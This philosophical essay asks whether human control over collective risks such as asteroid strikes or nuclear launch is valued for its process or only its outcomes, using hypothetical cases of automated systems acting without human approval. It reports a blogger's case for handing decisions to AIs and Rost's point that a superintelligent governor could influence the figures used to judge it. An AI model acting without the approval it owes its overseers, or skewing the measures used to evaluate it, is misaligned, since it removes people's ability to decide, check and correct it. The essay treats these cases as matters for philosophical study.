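# Whether human control over collective risks is valued for its process or only for its outcomes

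## What the question asks

A collective risk is a threat to a whole population that nobody can escape by a private choice, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth or a nuclear war. Someone or something has to decide how to respond to it. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything matters in a collective decision besides its outcome, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the dispute. Some think human control over these decisions is worth having only insofar as it makes disaster less likely. Others think it also matters who decides and how, even if everyone survives either way.

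In the first of two imagined cases, a network of telescopes detects an asteroid that will strike Earth in eight years. The automatic system that runs the network computes the orbit, launches a spacecraft and knocks the asteroid off course without human approval. There was ample time to get approval, but the designers never built in that step. Nobody dies, and governments find out from the system's log once the danger is over.

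In the other case, sensors report missiles heading for a country that has nuclear weapons and has handed the launch decision to a machine. Within a minute the machine classifies the report as false and does not launch. It is right. (A harder variant: the report is true, the machine launches, and launching was the correct decision by whatever standard the reader accepts. That is a very large supposition.)

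What, if anything, went wrong?

Both cases remove the usual complaint that the machine might make a mistake. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, points out that safety is the main reason people give for keeping a human in charge of AI-enabled weapons, and that this reason disappears if a weapon works better without a human. Anyone who still objects to the two cases needs a different reason. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy seems to think people do not have one. In remarks in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle*, he lists nuclear response among the things machines already control in some cases, and adds that people accept machines being in control "as long as they make good decisions". He means decisions that people would make themselves if they had enough intelligence, data and time.

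The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that when some people have power over others, there are objections from individual freedom, social equality and a community's right to govern itself, whatever the power is for. A good enough result might override these objections, but they would still apply.

### Outcomes, process and two kinds of value

The outcome of a decision is what happens in the end, such as who lives or what burns. The process is who made the decision, by what procedure and for what reasons. The outcome is defined here to exclude the process, because if "a human decided" could be part of the outcome, everybody would count as caring only about outcomes and there would be nothing to argue about.

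Many complaints about process are actually about outcomes. Suppose the launch machine held fire only because of a loose wire. Holding fire was the right outcome, but there would still be good reason to switch the machine off, because it will probably fail next time. Similarly, a citizen who worries that engineers will forget how to deflect asteroids if a machine always does it is worried about later outcomes. A fair comparison between two procedures therefore has to give them the same chances of the same outcomes.

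A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because their needs are met, which is good perhaps because it pleases them, and at some point the only reply left is that it just is good. The same questions apply to the launch decision. One person might say an officer should decide because officers catch false alarms that would otherwise kill millions. On this view, the officer's role has instrumental value because it saves lives. Someone else might say it just is good for people to make such a decision themselves, and so give human control final value.

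Many authors write "intrinsic value" where "final value", meaning value for its own sake, would be more exact. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected to this in 1983, arguing that whether something is good for its own sake is a separate question from whether its goodness comes from its internal properties or from its relations to other things. Her example is an enamelled frying pan, which can be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which is perhaps an ordinary pen apart from that history. If human control over a launch has final value, it presumably has it in the way the pen does, because two launch orders could have the same wording and timing and differ only in who gave them.

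A luxurious frying pan can be valued both for its own sake and because it cooks, so one thing can have both kinds of value. Even strong evidence that human control makes people safer therefore doesn't settle whether safety is the only reason to want it. Korsgaard adds that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes only on condition that the instruments are useful. Human control might likewise be worth having in itself only as long as it works tolerably well, and lose all its value once it reliably gets people killed.

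*A new control problem?* (Nyholm 2022) asks nearly the same question about AI. Nyholm observes that people who worry about losing control of AI usually treat control as a means to safety. He doubts that safety is the only reason to value it, since people admire self-control, or a gymnast's control over her body, partly for its own sake. But he also thinks that control over another adult is bad in itself, so he recommends always asking "who is controlling whom or what". If only a president can order a nuclear launch, a human has a great deal of control, but most of the people whose lives depend on the decision have no say in it.

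### Three questions about who decides

The phrase "human control" runs together at least three questions:

- Does any human decide?
- Which humans decide?
- Do the people whom the decision affects have a say in it?

In the asteroid case above, the answer to the opening question seems to be a clear no, although people designed the system and gave it standing instructions. Lazar suggests that the power really belongs to a system's makers if the system only applies rules they wrote or stays under their effective control. If it has learned its own way of working and runs at a speed and scale they cannot control, then perhaps the system itself has the power.

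How much human involvement is enough also depends on why people want it. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* compares two reasons from the debate over autonomous weapons. Some people want a person to be legally responsible, and the law can arrange that by making the owner liable for whatever the weapon does, even if nobody was watching when it fired. Others hold that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, and most versions of that argument require a human to take the final step. Both reasons might explain unease about the launch machine, but only the dignity argument requires an officer at the console.

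If a billionaire with a private rocket company deflected the asteroid instead of the automatic system, a human would have made the decision. Many people who disliked the automatic system would dislike this just as much, which suggests that they objected to more than the absence of a human. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the point with the question of why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, gets to set my bail conditions. Joe has no right to set them, even if he is wise and fair.

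Lazar gives a real case of this kind from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people, and the apps were expected to work best when combined with the manual tracing that health workers were already doing. Combining them risked creating a central database of who had met whom. To work properly on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves aside whether they struck the right balance. He finds it hard to accept that the companies made the decision, rather than the public health authorities of democratic countries. Humans made this decision about a collective risk from start to finish, and perhaps made it well, so he objects only to which humans made it.

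Suppose instead that the right people decide, by ordinary legal standards, because the decision falls to the elected government of the only country with a suitable spacecraft. Everyone else on Earth would live or die by that government's decision without having voted for any of its members. According to a popular slogan, everyone affected by a decision ought to have a say in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls this more a conversation starter than a genuine principle. It is unclear whether "a say" means a vote or only the ability to bargain, as Canada can with the United States over acid rain. It is also unclear who counts as affected. If I buy a candy bar with money that I could have sent to a poor family abroad, have I affected that family? A threat to the whole planet makes this second question easier, since everyone alive is affected, but it leaves open whether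 they should have a vote or only the ability to bargain.

Everyone could also have a say without any human deciding on the day. This would happen if every country had held a referendum years earlier and agreed to build the automatic system and let it act alone.

### What people value and what they have reason to value

Psychologists can use surveys and experiments to investigate whether people value human control for its own sake, since that is a question about attitudes. It is a different question from whether people have reason to value it. Yampolskiy's remark that people accept good decisions by machines appears to be a claim about attitudes, and could be false. A poll in which nobody agreed with Lazar would not refute his claim that power needs more than good results to justify it.

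Whether people value human control is a separate question from whether it is valuable. In the early twentieth century G. E. Moore considered the idea that "good" just means what we desire to desire, and replied that one can always sensibly ask whether a thing we desire to desire is good. Philosophers still argue about how much this proves about the meaning of "good", but only the modest point matters here, that the question stays open after all the desires are known. People might want an officer at the launch console because they wrongly believe that officers make fewer mistakes. Majorities in many past societies were content for women to have no vote. Indifference doesn't settle the question either. If nobody minded the billionaire's rocket, governments might still have owed their citizens a say.

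The general principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone is called Hume's Law, and researchers in medical ethics have discussed for decades what it means for their surveys. *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* sets out the standard objection that such researchers derive what ought to be done from what people think, say or do. *Is Hume's Law a valid argument against empirical bioethics?* argues that it is not. *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* gives a more practical reply, that ethical arguments contain many factual assumptions, which research can investigate.

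The claim that people will not obey a decision that no human made is a factual premise that can be tested. Attitudes also matter in a less obvious way. If people value human control for its own sake and are miserable without it, then even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to preserve it, because misery is an outcome. That reason is instrumental and would vanish if people's attitudes changed.

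### Why collective risks differ from personal choices

A lot of the evidence on attitudes concerns personal matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, asked people, among other things, whether automation would reduce the value or fulfilment they get from doing a task themselves. The paper notes that this may happen even when the AI completes the task successfully, so the worry is purely about process. But people can make different choices about personal tasks, so I can cook my own dinner while my neighbour has a machine cook his.

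Individuals can also choose for themselves in medical treatment, where much more is at stake. *AI4People*, a set of ethical principles for AI, takes from medical ethics the idea that individuals have a right to decide which treatment they receive, and adds that people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide. A patient who distrusts a surgical robot can refuse it while another patient accepts it. Nobody can opt out of a decision about deflecting an asteroid, because the impact would not be limited to those who voted against deflection. Anyone who willingly leaves that decision to a machine also leaves everyone else's fate to it.

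So the decision binds everyone, and asking for each person's consent does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy explains that if I am free only under decisions I agree to, every decision needs unanimity, yet a main purpose of political procedures is to settle things when people disagree. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who analysed voting rules as economists, pointed out that the time and effort spent bargaining become enormous as a rule gets close to unanimity. The problem is worse for asteroids, because the asteroid keeps approaching while people bargain, so a right of veto would in effect let one person choose the impact for everybody.

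An error may also be irreversible, which limits the process that can follow it. Lazar's list of what makes power legitimate includes the chance to contest a decision, and the review and possible dismissal of officials who persistently misbehave. These safeguards suit officials who make many decisions, when the public survives the bad ones and can complain. A mistaken nuclear launch may leave nobody to hold an inquiry. Most of any process owed to people in such a case therefore has to come before the decision, when others write the rules and choose the machine or officer that will make it.

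### Three candidate answers

There are three main positions on whether process matters in its own right:

- Outcomes only: human control over a collective risk is worth exactly what it adds to the chances of a good outcome.
- Process as well: who decides and how also counts, however much is at stake.
- Process up to a point: who decides and how can make a difference to what ought to be done, but only while the stakes are below some level.

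Philosophers call the outcomes-only position instrumentalism. Proceduralism is the view that features of a procedure other than its results can help to justify it. Hardly anyone denies that outcomes matter, so the dispute is about whether anything else does.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value. They point out that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on which cancer treatments to develop. For readers who aren't persuaded, they offer a second argument, which belongs with the third position. They argue that taking away one person's vote would be worth it to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent, and they expect the benefits of letting wise AIs decide to be larger still.

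Lazar opposes this view, as do the writers Misa Inoue (2026) reports on, who hold that AI should not automate the parts of democratic decision-making that are valuable in themselves. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) even argues that high stakes strengthen the case for process, because the demand that power be used in the right way, and by people with the right to use it, has force precisely when a lot is at stake and somebody is governing others. Both claims about stakes can be true, since a demand can grow weightier as the stakes rise and still be outweighed if the value of the outcome grows faster. The second and third positions disagree largely about whether it does grow faster.

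Someone who cares only about outcomes will say that nothing went wrong in the asteroid case, assuming the system was as reliable as any alternative. Someone who thinks process always counts will say that the system or its builders wronged people by not asking them, and that saving them does not cancel the wrong, even if it was worth it. Someone who holds the third position would need to know how big the asteroid was before judging the case.

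## How to tell whether a process is valued apart from its results

People can care how they came to have something as well as whether they have it. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A guest arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted they take it. But if the host lets them choose, they pick a worse chair because they don't want to be the person who rushes for the best one. This behaviour makes sense if the guest cares how they get a chair as well as which one they get, though it looks inconsistent if we consider only where they end up sitting.

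Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is what happens in the end, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about. In his example, the culmination outcome is that a guest sits in the good chair, and the comprehensive outcome includes the guest's rush to get it. If an asteroid misses because a machine deflected it without asking anyone, the culmination outcome is only that it misses, and the rest is part of the comprehensive outcome.

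### Can someone who cares only about outcomes care about process?

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the standard reading of "outcome" is now broad and covers everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself. On this reading, a consequentialist can say that the outcome is better if a council rather than a machine ordered the deflection, and so can agree about every case with someone who values the process itself. A narrow sense of "outcome" keeps the two views distinct. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) sums up this sense as "what happens minus the fact that the agent made it happen".

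The broad reading has its own odd consequence. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one himself. If a broken promise is simply a bad outcome, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his, but most people think he shouldn't. Similarly, a government that counted each unapproved machine decision as a bad outcome would have a reason to let its own machine act without approval if that stopped two foreign machines from doing so. A government that thought it owed its own citizens a say would probably not reason this way. Consequentialists can avoid this result by letting Abe rank outcomes differently from a bystander, since he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

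Muñoz argues that the broad reading also undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. The theory attracts people through the idea that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong. According to Muñoz, that idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome, because then only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. But suppose a consequentialist says that killing one person is worse than letting five die, even though killing the one leaves fewer people dead. They are then distinguishing the two acts by something other than their effects, so they can't also hold that acting is nothing more than producing effects.

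Muñoz is writing about killing, but the argument seems to apply equally well to decisions about asteroids. Someone who prefers the council's deflection to an identical one by a machine has given up the idea that nothing can have gone wrong if everyone is alive and well, even if they call this a preference about outcomes. That simple idea made the outcomes-only position attractive.

### A model and a test

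The disagreement is easier to see if the value of a decision is split into two parts:

value = u(outcome) + w(process)

Here u is how good the outcome is, in the narrow sense, and w is whatever the process adds or takes away. Le Menestrel (2001) used a model of this kind in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*. Economists usually value a gamble by its expected utility, the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their chances. Le Menestrel argued that the pleasure or displeasure of gambling doesn't belong in that average because it concerns the process, and gave it a separate term.

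Nobody knows the outcome when they choose a procedure, so u has to be an average of this kind too. For two procedures A and B:

value of A − value of B = (average u under A − average u under B) + (w(A) − w(B))

According to the outcomes-only position, w is the same for every process. It need not be zero, because equal values cancel out when two processes are compared. In the equal-outcome test, A and B give the same chances of the same outcomes. The two averages of u are then equal, however the person values survival, money or anything else, so someone who cares only about outcomes must be indifferent between A and B. If a person still prefers one, w must differ between them.

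For example, let u be 100 if an asteroid misses the Earth and 0 if it hits. Ben cares only about outcomes. Ana cares about them just as much, but adds 2 points if an international council decides instead of an automatic system.

| Procedure | Chance of a miss | Value to Ben | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Council | 99% | 99 | 101 |
| Less reliable council | 98% | 98 | 100 |
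| Still less reliable council | 97% | 97 | 99 |

The top two rows are the equal-outcome test. Ben doesn't mind which procedure the world uses, and Ana prefers the council. The other rows show how strongly she prefers it. She sticks with the council until its chance of success falls to 97%, when she becomes indifferent. She would therefore accept up to two percentage points of extra risk to have the council decide, which means more expected deaths. Experimenters who measure control premiums look for the same point of indifference, usually in money.

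The extra risk Ana will accept to have the council decide also depends on the stakes. Suppose a much larger asteroid makes the gap between a miss and a hit 10,000 points instead of 100. If the council's deciding is still worth 2 points to her, she will now accept only a fiftieth of a percentage point of extra risk for it. She will still prefer the council in an equal-outcome test, but in practice she will nearly always side with Ben. To keep accepting two percentage points, she would have to value the process at 200 points. An equal-outcome test can therefore distinguish Ana from Ben, but it can't show whether she would give process much weight when a continent is at risk. Testing that requires offering her options with unequal chances of a hit and varying the stakes.

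A sum of u and w can't represent Korsgaard's point that people may value a thing for its own sake only on condition that it is useful. *Valuing Processes* (Sandbu 2007) describes a similar kind of value, called dependent non-instrumental value. A process may have to serve some function to have this value, even though the value comes from something else, such as what the process symbolises. If someone secretly disconnected a launch officer's key years ago, having an officer turn it is presumably worth nothing now, whatever it was worth before. The equal-outcome test still works for such values, since a preference between options with equal chances can't come from u, but a result found at 99% reliability may not hold at 50%.

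### What can spoil the test

Participants may not believe an experimenter who tells them that a machine and a council are equally reliable. Someone who has spent years using software that crashes might privately think the machine is only 90% reliable, and choose the council purely to get a better outcome.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, avoided this problem for small personal decisions. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. One always offered a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The other offered equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which the researchers kept adjusting to find the size at which the participant valued the two lotteries equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between the matched lotteries themselves instead of letting another person choose. Since both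 lotteries suited the participant equally well, doubts about the other person's judgment gave them no reason to pay, yet many were willing to. The match is never perfect, so the researchers also estimated how much a participant could still gain by choosing well. For the half of the sample whose earlier choices were highly consistent, this was less than 1% of what the lotteries were worth to them.

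A similar experiment about asteroids would offer two deflection plans that were equally good for everyone and ask who should pick one. This would keep distrust of the machine from affecting the answers, but it would also leave out most of what people care about, which is who decides whether to act at all. I doubt many would mind who picked between equally good plans.

A two-player experiment comes closer to a shared decision. *Purely procedural preferences*, by Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, compares three ways to split a sum of money. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to take what they get. In an ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In a yes-no game, the other player has to accept or refuse without seeing the offer. If the offer is the same in each game and the other player would accept it anyway, the payments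 are the same and only the players' rights differ. Players were also asked what they expected each other to do, which matters because a player who expects a lower offer when they have no veto has an outcome-based reason to want one. An earlier version of the paper, by Miettinen, Chlass and Guth, reports that players preferred some procedures to others. A country might similarly want a veto over a deflection mission that it intends to support.

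Later effects, such as lost skills, also make it hard to tell whether people value the process itself. If a machine handles one missile alert well, governments may give less thought to handing the next crisis to a machine, and whoever controls the machine may use the power for something else. These may be excellent reasons to keep a human in charge, but they concern outcomes. An experimenter can try to exclude them by stipulating that engineers will use the system once and then dismantle it. But that case is so unlike real life that people may answer from habits formed in a world where precedents matter.

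People can object to concentrated power because of its outcomes or because of the process itself. A citizen who fears what a future president will do with the launch machine is worried about an outcome, while one who objects to anybody having that much power over them, even somebody certain never to misuse it, is objecting to the process.

People may also enjoy deciding, or sleep better because an officer is on duty, but these are outcomes and so belong in u. Le Menestrel puts the pleasure of gambling under process, so an experiment using his definition could find a preference about process where one using a stricter definition would not. One way to remove such feelings is to suppose that everyone on Earth, including every official, will always believe that a council ordered the deflection, when in fact the machine did it alone. Everyone then feels the same as if the council had decided.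 If someone still thinks the council should have decided, feelings are not their reason. People who enjoy having a say may also want it for other reasons, and may enjoy it because they think it matters.

Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that positions of power should be open to everyone on a fair basis, even if closing some of them would make everybody better off. Those shut out could rightly complain although they had gained from the arrangement. This case supports valuing process for itself less clearly than it first appears to, because part of Rawls's explanation is that these people miss the self-realisation that comes from carrying out social duties with skill, which he calls one of the main forms of human good. Ben can include that good in u like any other, and then the people shut out have not had an equally good outcome.

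Finally, people may judge a procedure by what happened instead of by the chances beforehand. Anyone would prefer a well-designed launch machine to the one that held fire because of a loose wire, but that preference isn't evidence about w, because the two machines never had the same chances of going wrong. The equal-outcome test therefore has to compare what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prospects, meaning full sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

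The chances also have to match for each person, not only in total. For example, engineers might be unable to stop an asteroid but able to steer it towards either of two cities of the same size. If they draw lots, each city has an even chance of survival. If a machine always protects the richer city, the same number of people die, but the residents of the poorer city have no chance of survival. Someone who prefers drawing lots might care only about how the chances are shared out, not about who or what makes the decision.

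### Whether there is a right answer to find

It is easier to believe that only results matter if there is a correct result for the procedure to reach. Rawls distinguishes three cases:

- **Perfect procedural justice.** Several people want to share a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, and so has every reason to cut equal slices. There is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.
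- **Imperfect procedural justice.** A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if they are guilty. This standard is also independent of the procedure, but no set of rules meets it every time.
- **Pure procedural justice.** After a series of fair bets that everyone entered freely, any distribution of the money is fair, or at least not unfair. There is no independent standard, and the result is fair because a fair procedure led to it.

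Cutting a cake is a poor model for asteroid defence or nuclear launch. Making the cutter take the last slice works because a person who cuts badly gets the worst piece, whereas a president who orders a launch from a bunker is sheltered from the worst of the results.

Judging whether missiles are on their way or whether an asteroid will hit is like a trial in some respects, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who decides. If finding that answer were the whole decision, it would be natural to choose the procedure that made the fewest serious mistakes. Even then, the process might matter, since Rawls says that the rules of a trial should serve the truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law". Many people would object to a secret trial even if it convicted the same people as an open one.

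Other parts of the decision may be more like the bets. How likely does an impact have to be before governments spend billions on preventing it? If a deflection might fail halfway and move the point of impact from one country to another, which country should bear the risk? It is not obvious that these questions have correct answers. Whether to retaliate against a real nuclear attack is a harder case. People disagree deeply about it, but many would say that killing millions to no purpose is wrong even if a fair vote approved it, which suggests that they believe in a standard independent of the vote.

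Under pure procedural justice, an outcome is fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. Rawls points out that almost any distribution of goods could have come about through fair gambles, so the fact that it could have does not make it fair. A machine might predict perfectly how the world would vote in a referendum on asteroid defence, and act on the prediction without holding one. If the vote is only a way to find an independently right answer, the prediction will do just as well. But if the vote is what makes the answer acceptable, a correct prediction cannot replace it, just as predicting that a gambler would win does not entitle him to the other players' money.

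Ben can reply that no question is like the bets. Rawls says that utilitarians can in principle judge every distribution by one standard, the greatest possible balance of satisfaction, so they treat all institutions as more or less imperfect ways to achieve it. Someone who rejects that standard, or doubts that any standard covers everything, has more room to value a process apart from its results.

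### Why people want the choice themselves

T. M. Scanlon's lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1988) help explain why Ana might give the council its extra 2 points. They describe three reasons why people want what happens to depend on their own choices, though Scanlon does not claim the list is complete.

- **Instrumental.** A diner usually gets a better meal by ordering it personally, because they know what they like. The reason disappears if they are drunk, or if a friend knows the cuisine better.
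- **Representative.** A man wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would get something she liked more if she chose it, because the present then expresses his feelings about her. (Scanlon's lectures use the word "demonstrative" for this, and Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, uses "representational".)
- **Symbolic.** If people normally make a certain choice for themselves, being denied it marks a person as less than competent. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, even if the clothes are fine.

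The instrumental reason belongs in u, and the others could explain a difference in w. But all of Scanlon's examples are personal choices, and some of the reasons apply to collective choices better than others.

A menu is useful because diners want different things. When an asteroid is coming, nearly everyone wants the same thing, so engineers would learn little from polling the whole planet. One vote among billions is also very unlikely to change the result. The instrumental reason for giving people a choice therefore becomes mostly a reason to have good decision-makers, although asking people is still informative where they differ, for instance over how much to pay for protection.

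Representative value is harder to transfer. My vote can express my view even if it changes nothing, but the deflection expresses my view only if I think of the council's decision as partly mine. Only some people think of their country's decisions this way. Freundt and colleagues' method is badly suited to detecting representative value, because someone who is indifferent between two options expresses very little by picking one.

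This value can also be negative. Scanlon's example is Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel who has to choose which of her two children will live. He thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more. A president who has to choose which cities to destroy might have the same reason to want somebody else, or a machine, to choose, though the people in those cities needn't share that reason.

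Scanlon adds that in moral argument, people's choices about what they wear and whom they live with carry great weight, while their choices about how other people live carry much less. With a collective risk, the two kinds of choice can't be separated, because a voter who helps decide whether the Earth is protected is deciding about their own life and everyone else's. The value of choice might give each person a claim to take part, but it hardly supports letting one person decide alone. This counts against giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since nearly all the lives at stake are other people's.

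Symbolic value seems to carry over best from individuals to groups, since a country or a group can be treated as incompetent just as a teenager can. Scanlon thinks a law that restricts people's choices for their own good is easiest to justify when they would otherwise risk a very serious loss, when they are likely to choose badly in the circumstances, when choosing expresses little about them, and when the tendency to choose badly is so common that the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior. A council of thirty governments that decided for the whole world would have trouble meeting the last condition, however well it decided. A machine that replaced every government might do better, since no nation would rank below another, but the people who built it and could still change its instructions would rank above everyone else.

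## Whether people are owed an equal say

Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice explain why people might like a say in a collective decision, but a right to a say is something stronger. If everyone has a right to a say over asteroid defence, a council that excludes some people wrongs them even if it saves their lives.

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004), who calls himself an egalitarian liberal and a democrat, argues against a right to an equal say. He begins with Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character declares that "things belong to people who are good for them". The play applies this first to land and later to political power. Arneson accepts the principle for political power, holding that people have a right to it only to the extent that giving it to them has the best consequences overall. It is wrong to give nobles power because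 of their birth, and Arneson thinks it is also wrong to hold that everyone is born with a right to an equal say.

### Arneson's argument step by step

*An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a teaching handout on Arneson's chapter, sets out the reasoning in steps. Two people have an equal say if they would have the same chance of influencing the result, supposing they had the same talents and were equally willing to put resources into politics. A gifted speaker can therefore have more influence than a shy person without having more of a say in this sense. A right is basic if people have it whether or not the law recognises it and whether or not it is useful for anything. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

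1. A right to an equal say gives a person significant power over other people's lives.
2. Only good results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives.
3. A basic right does not depend on its results for its justification.
4. So nobody has a basic right to an equal say.

The third premise is part of the definition of a basic right, so a defender of the right has to reject the first or the second.

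A single vote has almost no effect on the outcome in a large electorate, but the stakes can grow along with the electorate. If a voter had a one in eight billion chance of deciding a referendum on which eight billion lives depended, the vote would be worth one life on average. The real chance depends on how close the referendum is. A majority also clearly has power over a minority, even if no single member of the majority has much.

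A better objection is that the premise describes only half of what a vote does. My vote on asteroid defence gives me a little power over everyone else, but it also stops them from having all the power over me. If I lose my share, that power over my life goes to whoever makes the decision. Someone who demands an equal say may only want nobody else to have more power than they do, and might be just as happy to settle the matter by drawing lots.

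The premise that only good results can justify power over others is plausible for power over children. Parents have it largely because children do better that way, and a court can remove a child from a parent who does harm. The premise is less plausible for power over adults. Suppose a patient knowingly picks the worse of two surgeons. The patient's consent justifies that surgeon's great power over the patient's life, even though the other surgeon would get better results. Arneson could limit the premise to power over people who have not consented, which is the kind that matters here, since nobody can get the consent of eight billion people. But the better surgeon still may not operate on the patient by force, so good results are sometimes not enough. Some people will think that an equal say is the nearest thing to consent when real consent is impossible.

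The comparison with nobles also supports Arneson's argument less than it seems to, because a birthright that everybody has doesn't put anyone above other people the way a noble's does.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a consequence. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, democratic institutions are part of relating to each other as equals, not simply a means to it. If that is right, people lose some of their equality as soon as they lose the vote, before anyone has misused the extra power. Arneson could count this loss as a consequence, but only in the broad sense that includes the process.

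The handout reports Arneson's reply to people who value a community of equals. He argues that people are not equal in the ways that matter for politics, because they differ greatly in how hard they will work to find out what justice requires, and in how well they can explain a political vision or work out its details. He concludes that the only reasons for giving everyone a say are practical, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing their power. This seems to answer a different claim. People who speak of a community of equals usually mean that nobody's life counts for less than anyone else's, however much their skills differ.

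Arneson's argument implies that a machine should govern if it governs best, but somebody has to find out whether it does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a hypothetical superintelligent system that has authority over a limited area and at least tries to do its job. To judge the system by its results, people need measures of success that they know capture what they care about. If the system understands this better than any human, only the system can check the measures. It could also influence the figures that people use to judge it. The problem is smaller for deflecting asteroids, where astronomers can see for themselves whether an asteroid missed, than for deciding how much money or freedom to give up for a little more safety.

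### Treating people as equals in public

Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, argues for democracy from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. He adds that people disagree about justice, are often wrong, and tend to favour their own interests even when they are trying to be fair. It is therefore not enough for rulers to weigh everyone's interests equally in private. As Rost summarises the view, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise as equal treatment.

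Suppose a well-meaning council must decide how to share the risks of a deflection that might fail halfway. Some people think everyone should face the same risk, while others think poor countries should face less because they would find it harder to rebuild. Whichever principle the council picks, the people who reject it will see that the council has put its own judgment above theirs. An equal vote treats people equally in a way they can all recognise, even while they disagree about how to share the risks.

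An instrumentalist may ask why the equality has to be visible in the vote. The council could instead publish its casualty estimates and show that it had protected everyone equally. That would also be public, and people might care more about it. Christiano would reply that this assumes people agree about what equal protection is, which they do not. The reply is good where that disagreement is reasonable. It is weaker when a majority votes to steer an asteroid towards a small country, whose residents can see that having an equal vote did not help them. Christiano accepts that democratic authority has limits, and a majority exceeds them when it disregards some people's basic interests.

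Christiano's argument seems to count against machines that nobody can check or that nobody voted for, but much less against a machine that applies a rule people understand and chose. The automatic asteroid system ignores everyone's judgment equally, so in one way it ranks nobody above anyone else. But people also need to be able to see that it treats them as equals, and Rost points out that if the system's abilities are far beyond theirs, they may be unable to tell even when it does. A simple published rule would avoid this problem. For example, people could vote to deflect anything with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and have a machine carry out the rule.

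### Not being below anyone else

Many defences of democracy appeal to self-government or to giving people what they want. *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) rejects both and appeals to social equality instead. Kolodny (2023) applies the idea to much of political thought, arguing that people have a claim not to stand below anybody else. His extreme examples are bondage and caste. If a few people make the laws and everybody else must obey, those few stand above the rest. One way to prevent this is to give everyone the same opportunity to influence the laws.

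Officials always have more power than other people, so Kolodny needs to explain why they aren't all objectionable superiors. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, sets out Kolodny's answer that some conditions make a difference in power less bad or not bad at all. The difference may, for instance, be brief, limited to one area of life, easy to escape, or subject to rules that people make as equals. A council that meets once to deflect one asteroid has power only briefly and for one purpose, so its members are hardly objectionable superiors. A president's power to launch nuclear weapons lasts for years, and the people in range can't escape it.

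Philip Pettit thinks that people under a master's power object mainly to being at the master's mercy, and only secondarily to being his inferior. He defends the republican theory of freedom, according to which a person is dominated if another agent could interfere with their basic choices at will, even if it never does. Kolodny replies that this makes domination inescapable, because for any person there is some group that could overpower them if its members joined forces. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent who has power over someone from a possible agent who might come to have it. For example, a president with launch codes has that power now, but several officers who could steal the codes together do not have it if none of them has realised that they could.

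The two accounts also differ about foreigners. According to Kolodny, one person can be another's superior or inferior only if the two have a genuine relationship. A president and a farmer on another continent may have no such relationship, even though the president could have the farmer killed within the hour. If they don't, Kolodny's argument doesn't explain what is wrong with the president's power over the farmer, and Pettit's explains it better.

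Kolodny holds that only individual, natural persons can subordinate anyone, and that it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. A machine is not a natural person either, so on his view nobody can be its social inferior. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, conclude that people who share Kolodny's concern should often prefer machines to officials. They draw on his distinction between two kinds of equal procedure. Everyone has some influence in a positive procedure, such as a vote, while nobody has any in a merely equal one, such as a lottery. Kolodny thinks there is generally a reason to prefer the second kind, because a group can capture a vote and put itself above everyone else. He also sees something good in living under laws inherited from the dead, who cannot be anyone's superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think a machine that applies the law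 has the same advantage.

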